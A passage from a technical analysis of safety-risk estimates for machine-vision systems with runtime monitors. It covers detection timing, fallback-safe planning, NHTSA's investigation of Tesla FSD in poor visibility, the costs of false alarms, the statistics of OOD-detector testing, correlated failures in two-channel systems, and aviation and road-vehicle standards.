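| 1 s | 2.5 s | Stops 25 m before the vehicle |
| 2.5 s | 2.5 s | Hits it at about 52 km/h |
| 1 s | 5 s | Hits it at about 84 km/h |
| 6 s | 2.5 s | Hits it at 100 km/h |
| 1 s | none, car brakes | Stops 94 m before the vehicle |
| 4 s | none, car brakes | Stops 11 m before the vehicle |

With Farhad and colleagues' four-second batches, detection could take 6 seconds. A benchmark that ignored timing would count the glare as detected in every row.

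Response times also vary between drivers. With the glare detected after 1 second, a driver has at most 3.4 seconds to respond, so if a fifth of drivers take longer, a fifth of these correct alarms come too late. The catch rate in the risk equation should include only alarms that prevent the failure from doing harm:

$$d_{\text{effective}} = d_f \times P(\text{in time}\,|\,\text{correct alarm}) \times P(\text{fallback is safe}\,|\,\text{in time})$$

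In the stop-sign calculation, $d_f$ was 0.30. If 80% of correct alarms came in time and the fallback worked in 95% of those cases, the effective rate would be 0.23, and the allowed $p_f$ would drop from 0.0021 to 0.0019. The same correction applies to $d_o$, though it may be small for a satellite position check, because the border's location is known in advance and the software can warn the driver several minutes before the car reaches it. A warning about a dust cloud has to wait until a sensor detects the dust.

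### A planner that keeps a way out

The bound on $R$ assumed that the fallback always works. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) proposes a controller that makes this assumption more realistic by restricting what the machine does before any alarm. In the paper's example, a delivery drone lands when its vision fails, which creates a new hazard if the drone is above a road.

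Their method starts with a recovery set, which consists of states in which the machine can remain safe without the suspect perception. For the drone, this could be standing on the ground away from the road. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short sequence of moves, carries out only the first and then plans again. It works as follows:

- The developers choose how large a perception error the controller must tolerate.
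- At each step, the planner calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan may use only measurements that remain reliable when the network fails, such as speed. It must lead to the recovery set despite any tolerated perception error and any expected disturbance, such as wind.
- Both plans begin with the same move, so the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan after making it.
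- If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine follows the fallback plan from the previous step. Once it reaches the recovery set, it stays there.

The fallback plan relies on the last position estimate before the alarm, so the monitor must raise the alarm no later than the first error above the tolerated limit. A higher limit causes fewer alarms but makes the machine move more cautiously in normal operation, because the planner has to allow for larger errors.

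Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone crossing a strip of ground where it must not land. Their controller kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and moved on once it had found a safe path to a site on the far side. With another controller, which looked for a landing site only after the vision had failed, the drone came down on the strip. Both controllers had a perfect monitor, so the difference came entirely from planning ahead.

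For an imperfect monitor, the researchers adapted the conformal method of Luo and colleagues. From each calibration run, they take only the monitor's score at the first moment when the perception error exceeds the limit. Using one score per run avoids treating correlated frames as independent evidence. The probability that the monitor raises no alarm by that moment is then at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \text{TV},$$

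where $\delta$ is a tolerance chosen by the developer and $n$ is the number of calibration runs with an excessive error. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the states and scores at that moment differ between calibration and operation. If TV is 0.2, a bound of 10% becomes 30%. Sinha and colleagues can set it to zero only if the environment stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller, with a supervisor that knows the true error and triggers the fallback.

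The method was tested in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with an aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of the runway's centre line while taxiing. A network estimated the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images. Its 40,000 training images all came from clear mornings, but the test runs also included rain, snow and darkness. The controller tolerated errors of up to 1.3 m in position and 7° in heading. The monitor's score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

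The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The miss rate stayed within its bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for bounds as low as 5%. With a bound of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have failed. The other stops were unnecessary for safety, although the perception error may have exceeded the limit in those runs.

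Sinha and colleagues emphasise that calibration needed far fewer samples than training, but they count calibration samples in runs and training samples in images. Each run contains many images for which the developers need to know the true position. The test shows only that the method works when calibration and test runs come from the same mixture of weather. For weather missing from the calibration runs, the TV term is unknown, so the developers have no useful bound. The method also assumes that the fallback measurements are always accurate, and it has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

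A recovery set can be hard to find on a motorway. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, both cars had stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. A car stopped in a traffic lane is not in a safe state, whatever made it stop. The planner would need to keep a stopping place within reach, such as a spot on the hard shoulder, and a way to get there without the dazzled camera.

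### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a runtime monitor in cars on public roads. The monitor is part of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which perceives the road only with cameras. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added the monitor, a "degradation detection" function. It should detect when conditions such as glare or dust impair the cameras, and warn the driver, who is the fallback.

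NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and began with four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026, the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, found that FSD had either not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes combine a perception failure with the lack of a useful alarm, which is what $R$ measures.

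Tesla started developing an update to the function on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it. Tesla had publicly claimed in April 2025 that a new capability, "direct photon counting", eliminated the camera problems caused by glare.

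On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening summary, the agency raised concerns about both the original function and the updated one. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them correspond directly to steps in the time budget:

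- the time from when an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it
- the time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- the time from first detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement
- any braking or steering at or before disengagement
- research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene
- for each crash, the time since the last visibility alert and the speed at impact.

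NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. A risk estimate would have to count these as undetected. For two versions of the function, the agency requested the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the test data. It also requested the fleet's monthly mileage by driving mode. Together with records of how often visibility deteriorates, these figures could support an estimate of the miss rate if the test data represent the roads where people use FSD.

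Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer, and its answers do not appear to be public. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as an engineering analysis and listed no recall from it in its timeline. In November, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early users. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the new version improves how the car adjusts its speed in bad weather. Its driver monitoring works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but is less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. If drivers pay less attention as a result, they will respond more slowly at higher speeds, when they have less time to react.

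None of these NHTSA documents concludes that FSD has a defect, and the July letter refers to an "alleged defect". The function's design isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed because of its score, its threshold or the way it alerts drivers.

The nine crashes also aren't enough to calculate a miss rate, which depends on how often poor visibility created a danger, including the times when the function warned the driver and no crash followed. Nine misses in 90 such situations would be a miss rate of 10%, but nine in 9,000 would be 0.1%. The count itself may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency suspects that this led to under-reporting.

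The nine cases include only situations that ended in a crash and leave out those in which the original function warned the driver successfully, so three out of nine is not the updated function's catch rate across all dangerous situations. If the update prevented a third of such crashes, it would raise the share of dangerous situations handled from 90% to 93%, or from 50% to 67%, depending on how many the original function handled. The estimate of a third is very uncertain, because with nine independent cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70%.

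### What false alarms cost

A developer could make the function warn earlier by lowering the amount of evidence it needs for an alarm, but it would then also raise more false alarms. If the fallback is automatic braking, each of these can cause a rear-end collision. Let $\nu_d$ be the number of dangerous situations per hour that would end in a collision without an alarm, $\phi$ the number of needless braking events per hour, and $c$ the probability that one of them causes a collision. The monitor then prevents, on balance,

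$$\nu_d\,d_{\text{effective}} - \phi\,c$$

collisions per hour. Suppose there is one dangerous situation in 100,000 hours and the monitor prevents 40% of the resulting collisions. If one needless braking event in 10,000 causes a collision, the benefit disappears when the car brakes needlessly once every 25 hours. An OOD detector that raises false alarms every few seconds, as in the earlier example, would be far too unreliable to control the brakes directly. (The formula counts all collisions equally, so the calculation would need weights if one type were more severe.)

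NHTSA has also investigated needless braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed that investigation on 2 July 2026 because the braking had shown little hazard to drivers. This suggests that $c$ may be small for that kind of braking, but it provides little evidence about a fallback that brakes harder or stops the car completely in a traffic lane.

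With a human fallback, false alarms can also make correct ones less useful, because drivers who get many needless warnings may learn to ignore them. Suppose a sensitive monitor catches 90% of dangerous situations, but drivers respond in time to only half of its correct alarms. A less sensitive monitor catches 70%, and drivers respond in time to 80% of its correct alarms. If every timely response prevents the harm, the sensitive monitor prevents harm in 45% of dangerous situations and the less sensitive one in 56%. Testers therefore have to measure drivers' responses at the false-alarm rate that drivers would experience on the road. A simulator study in which every alarm is real would probably overestimate how often drivers respond in time.

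Drivers may still be inattentive even if false alarms become rarer. Digital Trends describes automation complacency, in which drivers become less vigilant because the system handles routine driving smoothly. These drivers may trust an alarm but need several seconds to work out what is happening.

Alert design involves a similar trade-off. A less obtrusive alert annoys drivers less when it is false, but they may take longer to notice it when it is real. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise and respond to the need to intervene. It also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had affected the share of real problems that the system detects.

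Developers can reduce the trade-off by using two thresholds. At the first weak signs of poor visibility, the car slows gently, and it alerts the driver or stops only when the evidence is stronger. In the motorway example, a car already travelling at 80 km/h when the glare began would have 7.1 seconds for detection and response instead of 4.9. A false alarm at the lower threshold would usually add only a little driving time, but developers would still have to check how following traffic reacts to the slowdown.

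## How the detector's own error rate limits the risk estimate

To choose between two alarm thresholds, a developer needs to know what share of dangerous situations each one catches. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that these shares are known. For detectors of unfamiliar inputs, they are often little better than guesses, and any error in $d_f$ or $d_o$ carries over into the estimate of $R$.

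### No fair sample from outside

The developer of an OOD detector has many examples from inside the ODD but no representative ones from outside. Kläs and colleagues describe this as one-class classification, in which a program has to recognise a boundary after seeing only one side of it. A tester can measure the false-alarm rate with the inside examples, and can rank detectors by running them all on the same collection of outside images. But nobody knows how that collection relates to the exits from the ODD that the machine will encounter, so the test gives no absolute value for $d_o$.

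Suppose a tester photographs foreign signs, deep snow and flooded roads, and the detector misses 1% of the pictures. The tester doesn't know what share of all exits from the ODD these three kinds make up. If they make up half, $d_o$ can be anywhere between 0.495 and 0.995, depending on how the detector handles the other half. If they make up a tenth, the range is 0.099 to 0.999.

The value of $p_o$ is also hard to determine. Fang and colleagues note that ordinary training data contain no information about how common OOD inputs are, so their share could be anything from 0 to just under 1. Fleet records help, but include only the exits that somebody recognised.

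Leaving learned detectors out of the calculation, as Kläs and colleagues do, can make the estimate too high but never too low, as long as the detector's alarms do no harm themselves. The estimate of $p_f$ also depends on a sample that may not be representative, but a developer can send cars along approved roads at random times and record what they see. There is no such procedure for everything else. This difference shrinks once a fleet has been in service for a few years, because people can then search its recordings for past exits. A random sample of these could support a number for exits of the same kinds.

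### How many exits a test needs

Even a fair sample has to be large. If a detector's true miss rate is $m$, it catches $n$ independent exits in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $d_o$ is at least 0.999, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

exits without a miss.

| Detection rate to be shown | No misses, 95% confidence | One miss, 95% confidence |
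|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A detector that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. One that misses 1 exit in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 2,995 exits and so failing. One that misses 1 in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of failing.

If 1 demand in 1,000 arises outside the ODD, a fleet collects 2,995 exits in about 3 million demands. At five stop signs per hour, that takes 600,000 hours, or 300 days for 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day. A large operator could manage this, but finding the exits is harder because people have to do it without the detector's help. If they review only the recordings the detector flagged, they will never see the exits it missed, and it will appear to have caught them all.

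Making exits rarer doesn't shorten the test. If the target is one in a million and exits occur in 1 of 100,000 demands, a detection rate of 0.9 is enough and the tester needs only 29 exits, but collecting them still takes about 3 million demands. For any target $T$ below $p_o$, the test takes roughly $3/T$ demands, as many as testing the whole system directly. Splitting the risk into terms saves testing only if the developers can produce exits on purpose, for example by driving back and forth across a border. They then have to show that these exits resemble the ones that happen by themselves.

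### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose a network fails on 1 input in 1,000, and its monitor missed 1% of the cases it should have flagged in a test. Multiplying the two rates gives an unflagged failure for 1 input in 100,000. This is right only if the monitor does as well on the network's failures as it did on the test cases. If it misses half of the failures because the network and the monitor often fail on the same inputs, the rate is 1 in 2,000, or 50 times as high.

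Measuring $d_f$ on the network's own failures already accounts for this dependence. The mistake is to take the 1% from another source, such as an OOD benchmark, artificially inserted faults or the failures of an earlier version of the network.

Safety engineers know the problem from systems with two separately developed programs, or channels, for the same task. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe experiments in which such programs did not fail independently. The usual explanation is that some demands are hard for both programs, as fog was for the camera and the lidar. A second channel can still help a great deal. Airbus flight controls have apparently had no critical failure where they use diverse software. But there is very little evidence about how much diversity helps on average, and its effect in a particular system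 remains very difficult to estimate.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for one special arrangement. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults at all. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel contains any fault. The argument runs as follows:

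- If the simple channel has no fault, it never fails, so the plant is safe whatever the complex channel does.
- If it has a fault, assume the worst, namely that it fails every time the complex channel fails.
- Whether the simple channel has a fault is settled before any demand arrives, so it reveals nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on this one.

The probability that both fail is therefore at most $p_A\,p_B$, and this bound doesn't require estimating a covariance. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

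The two channels may still share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for this and assume that both channels certainly fail if such a cause exists:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + p_A\,p_B$$

They propose 0.00001 for $C$, in line with the limits that British assessors place on claims of this kind. With $p_A = 0.001$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the bound is 0.00002. Making $p_B$ ten times smaller lowers the bound only to 0.000011. No further work on the simple channel can bring it below 0.00001, so the bound cannot meet a target of one in a million with this value of $C$.

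The argument doesn't help a learned OOD detector, because tests have already shown that such detectors miss some inputs. The probability of imperfection, $p_B$, is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than for the network alone. A satellite position check is a better candidate, since its program may be simple enough to be free of faults. But Littlewood and Rushby warn that engineers can't claim a perfect match between the property a monitor checks and the event it is meant to detect. How well the two match varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability.

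In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. An OOD detector that flags a rare but real situation could likewise trigger a harmful response.

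Shared parts can also disable a monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe because their tanks had run empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured the fuel levels and generated a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. The aircraft's logic still classified one of them as healthy, even though its commands were not reaching the pumps.

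For a system that runs continuously under a simple monitor, the corresponding bound on unflagged failures per hour is $M + F_A P_B$. Here $F_A$ is the main system's hourly failure rate, $P_B$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure, and $M$ is the hourly rate of failures caused by parts that both use. If $F_A$ is 0.0001 and $P_B$ is 0.001, then $F_A P_B$ is 1 in 10 million. If the network and the monitor share a camera that silently fails once in a million hours, the camera adds ten times as much to the bound.

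Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, address these limits in a design for driverless freight trains. They conclude from the available performance data that a single sensor channel based on a neural network can't meet the railway's tolerable hazard rate. They therefore combine two channels and let the train react if either reports an obstacle. To make the channels independent, they recommend either using conventional image processing for one of them or using two differently trained networks. The second option looks weak given Littlewood and Rushby's paper, since both networks may well be prone to miss the same grey obstacle at dusk. Conventional image processing would probably share fewer failures with a network, but dark images are hard for both.

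### Averages and the worst event

An average can also hide the events that matter most. Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objects to the usual practice of treating all OOD risk alike and reducing it on average, because a single severe incident can destroy trust in a system. He proposes assessing the expected maximum risk within a limited number of samples, which is the loss from the worst event in, say, 1,000 inputs, averaged over many such sets.

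Suppose that ordinary errors occur on 1 input in 100 and cost 1 unit each. Undetected OOD inputs occur once in 100,000 and cost 100 units each. On average, the OOD inputs cause only 9% of the loss. The expected maximum depends on how many inputs the system processes:

| Number of inputs | Chance of at least one undetected OOD input | Expected worst loss | Share due to OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
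| 100 | 0.1% | 0.7 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10.4 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 63.6 | 99% |

For a robot that processes 100 inputs before an inspection, a better OOD detector would hardly change the expected worst loss. For a fleet that processes 100,000, a detector that missed a tenth as many OOD inputs would reduce it from 63.6 to about 10.4. Vasiliuk also uses the outlier rate and the number of samples to determine when OOD detection is essential and when it is redundant. On popular image benchmarks, he finds that errors on familiar inputs often dominate the overall risk, and he advises developers to work on those errors once the system handles OOD inputs well enough. In the stop-sign example, too, failures inside the ODD contributed about seven times as much to $R$ as exits did.

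The expected maximum can't replace the sum of frequency times harm. It counts only the worst event, so ten fatal crashes in a year score the same as one. It also depends on the number of inputs chosen, so a manufacturer could make the result look better by choosing one trip instead of a year of fleet operation. It is more useful as a second figure beside $R$, reported with the period it covers.

### Rates that change in service

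All of these quantities can change after the tests. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, sampling bias, and more rain or fog than the developers expected. A software fault can have the same effect, for example if one module reports the temperature in Fahrenheit and another reads it as Celsius.

In the stop-sign example, suppose that tests support a bound of 0.002 on $p_f$, with $d_f = 0.30$ and $d_o = 0.495$ as before. $R$ then stays below its target of 0.002 until $p_o$ reaches about 0.0012. If $p_o$ starts at 0.0005 and grows by 0.0002 a year, the estimate expires after about three and a half years. But if ageing cameras reduce $d_f$ from 0.30 to 0.10, $R$ immediately rises above the target, to 0.00205, even with $p_o$ still at 0.0005.

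An operator can easily see when the alarm rate changes, but not when the miss rate does. A detector that has become less sensitive may raise fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement. To notice the loss, the operator has to keep labelling a random sample of recordings, including ones without an alarm. Hodge and colleagues want developers to have, before deployment, an update strategy that states what to do immediately after an alert, how to judge its impact and how to correct the cause.

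### Reporting a range

Because $d_o$ is so uncertain, it makes sense to report $R$ for the full range of values $d_o could take. Changing $d_o$ can change $R$ by at most $p_o$, because $d_o$ enters $R$ through the term $p_o(1-d_o)$. The table uses the stop-sign example with $p_f = 0.002$ and a target of 0.002.

| $p_o$ | $d_f$ | $d_o$ | $R$ | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.00165 | yes |
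| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.00225 | no |
| 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.00190 | yes |
| 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.00142 | yes |
| 0.005 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.00639 | no |
| 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.00392 | no |
| 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.00164 | yes |

If 1 demand in 2,000 arises outside the ODD, the system meets its target even when $d_o$ is zero, so the developer doesn't need to establish how good the learned detector is. The developer can report that $R$ lies between 0.0014 and 0.0019 for any value of $d_o$, and claim the upper value. If 1 demand in 200 arises outside the ODD, whether the system meets its target depends on $d_o$. A safety case that passes only with $d_o = 0.95$ needs evidence for that number, and a developer without such evidence would do better to reduce $p_o$.

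The value of $d_f$ matters even when exits are rare, because the system misses its target without the failure monitor. But testers can measure $d_f$ on recorded failures, so the system's dependence on the monitor is easier to defend.

### Updating the estimate from operation

Experience on the road can narrow the range. In Bayesian inference, assessors start with a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about $R$ and revise it as evidence arrives. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, so in a conservative version of the method they make a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that $R$ is at most 0.001", and use the least favourable distribution that agrees with it.

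Let $q$ be the assessors' initial probability that $R$ is at most $\epsilon$, and let $T$ be a target above $\epsilon$. After $n$ independent demands without an unflagged failure,

$$P(R \le T) \ge \frac{q(1-\epsilon)^n}{q(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-q)(1-T)^n}.$$

The least favourable distribution places all the unfavourable belief just above $T$, where a clean record is most easily explained by luck. With $q = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 0.002$, the probability that the system meets its target rises from 90% to 96% after 1,000 demands without failure and to 99.5% after 3,000. The assessors reach 95% after 747 demands, while a test without any initial belief needs 1,497 for 95% confidence, although the two percentages don't mean quite the same thing. For 99.99%, the assessors need more demands than the test, about 7,000 against 4,601, because the remaining 10% of doubt takes a long time to overcome.

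A single unflagged failure reduces the bound to zero. The assessors' statement allows $R$ to be exactly 0, and the least favourable distribution places all the favourable belief at that value, where a failure is impossible. The assessors can avoid this by also stating a lower limit for $R$. If they are certain that $R$ is at least 0.0001, the probability after one failure in 3,000 demands is still 98.9%.

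The update assumes that nothing changes in the meantime and that someone notices every unflagged failure. If a car passes a stop sign without slowing and meets no traffic, the failure leaves no obvious trace, so the operator would have to compare the recordings with a map of known signs to find it.

### The dispute over numerical credit

Giving a monitor credit means setting $d_f$ or $d_o$ above zero. Kläs and colleagues give learned OOD detectors no credit. In their view, the decision depends mainly on whether a representative sample or usable operating data exist.

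*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives even stricter performance requirements for the learned part of an emergency braking system that has only one channel. Any fault in one element compromises the whole channel, so each element gets a stricter target than it would in a redundant design. The paper presents this as a tolerable worst case and a safe starting point, and leaves thorough validation of the method to future work.

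Aviation experts have also argued against relying on monitors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops machine vision for aircraft, studied a camera system for spotting other aircraft in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). They discuss an industry standard, ASTM F3269-17, in which a trusted monitor supervises an untrusted complex function and switches to a trusted backup if something goes wrong. EASA and Daedalean raise several objections:

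- A simple and safe backup may not exist, since stopping is not safe on a motorway or a runway.
- Recognising danger may take a monitor as complex as the function it supervises. The developers could then probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the function itself.
- The monitor, the switch and the backup can interact in unexpected ways and make the whole aircraft less safe.
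- Even a perfect monitor only detects the function's failures, so the function may still fail too often to be useful.

They conclude that adding such a monitor can't lower the assurance level required of the network, its tracking software and its OOD detector, which they treat as one unit. An assurance level determines how rigorously developers have to build and check a component. They leave open whether future work could justify a lower level.

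This position still allows some credit for OOD detection. EASA and Daedalean call the OOD detector an essential part of the system and want developers to analyse it statistically, like the network itself. They also want a careful analysis of the residual probability that an OOD input goes undetected. Kläs and colleagues would answer that there are no data from which to calculate that probability. The two groups agree on simple measurements such as altitude, location and time of day, and differ mainly on detectors that learn from images.

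Other researchers do calculate risk using learned detectors, under stated assumptions. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses OOD detectors' outputs to estimate how often the input distribution has shifted. It then combines this estimate with the network's probability of being correct with and without a shift, in a binary tree.

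A simple version of such a calculation shows how much depends on the detector's own error rates. If the detector raises alarms on a share $a$ of inputs, has a false-alarm rate of $f$ and catches a share $d$ of shifted inputs, the share of shifted inputs is

$$\pi = \frac{a-f}{d-f}.$$

Suppose $f$ is 5%, the detector raises alarms on 6% of inputs, and the network is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and 60% of shifted ones.

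| Assumed catch rate $d$ | Share of shifted inputs | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3% | 98.5% |
| 40% | 2.9% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 91.2% |

The alarms are the same in every row. Someone who takes $d$ from a benchmark that is easier than real road conditions will underestimate both the number of shifted inputs and the number of errors.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a more cautious form of credit. Its monitor works like a traffic light and has two guarantees, one on its confidence when it classifies an input as safe or unsafe, and one on the probability that it can classify a future input confidently. If it could do so for 98% of inputs and wrongly called 0.1% of those safe, a risk estimate would have to count the other 2% as alarms and include a fallback for them. This reflects the monitor's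 uncertainty better than forcing a verdict on every input. However, the 98% would itself be estimated from samples, and it would hold for future inputs only if they came from the same distribution.

### What the standards require

The main standards for road vehicles leave numerical limits to developers. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera system not recognising a pedestrian. Developers who follow it set their own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. None of the three appears to set a maximum miss rate for an OOD detector. Gleirscher and colleagues cite UL 4600 for how to demonstrate safety, but take their numerical limit from a railway safety integrity level.

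Aviation rules for machine learning are still being drafted. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual fields of aviation.

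EASA and Daedalean's study of the traffic-detection system includes a worked hazard assessment. It considers the system once as an aid to a pilot and once as part of a fully autonomous aircraft, and grades each failure by its effect. These are the grades for a complete loss of the function:

| Loss of traffic detection | With a pilot | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
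| Flagged, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Not flagged, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Not flagged, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

An alarm improves the outcome by two grades when a pilot can look out for the other aircraft, but by only one when an autonomous aircraft is already on a collision course. With a pilot, the assessment gives all flagged failures the same grade. It assumes that pilots stay as alert as they would be without the system, which may be optimistic given how drivers respond to automation. It does not count air traffic control as a safeguard. If the system keeps running below 300 feet, where it should be silent, needless alerts about traffic on the ground count as a major failure because they add to the crew's workload during take-off and landing.

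The public version omits the fault tree and assurance levels for confidentiality, so it contains no numerical limit for the OOD detector. Littlewood and Rushby explain where such a limit could come from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these should occur in the life of the fleet, each failure may happen at most about once in a billion hours.

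If that limit applied to the autonomous aircraft, and it met another aircraft on a collision course once every 1,000 hours, the system could have an unflagged failure in at most one in a million encounters. If the network failed in one in 1,000 encounters, the monitor would need to catch at least 99.9% of those failures. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch 2,995 failures without a miss. The network would take about 3 billion flight hours to produce that many failures, which is 300 times the total hours the fleet would fly in its lifetime. The developers would have to use staged or simulated encounters instead, and show that the network and the monitor fail in them as they would in real encounters.
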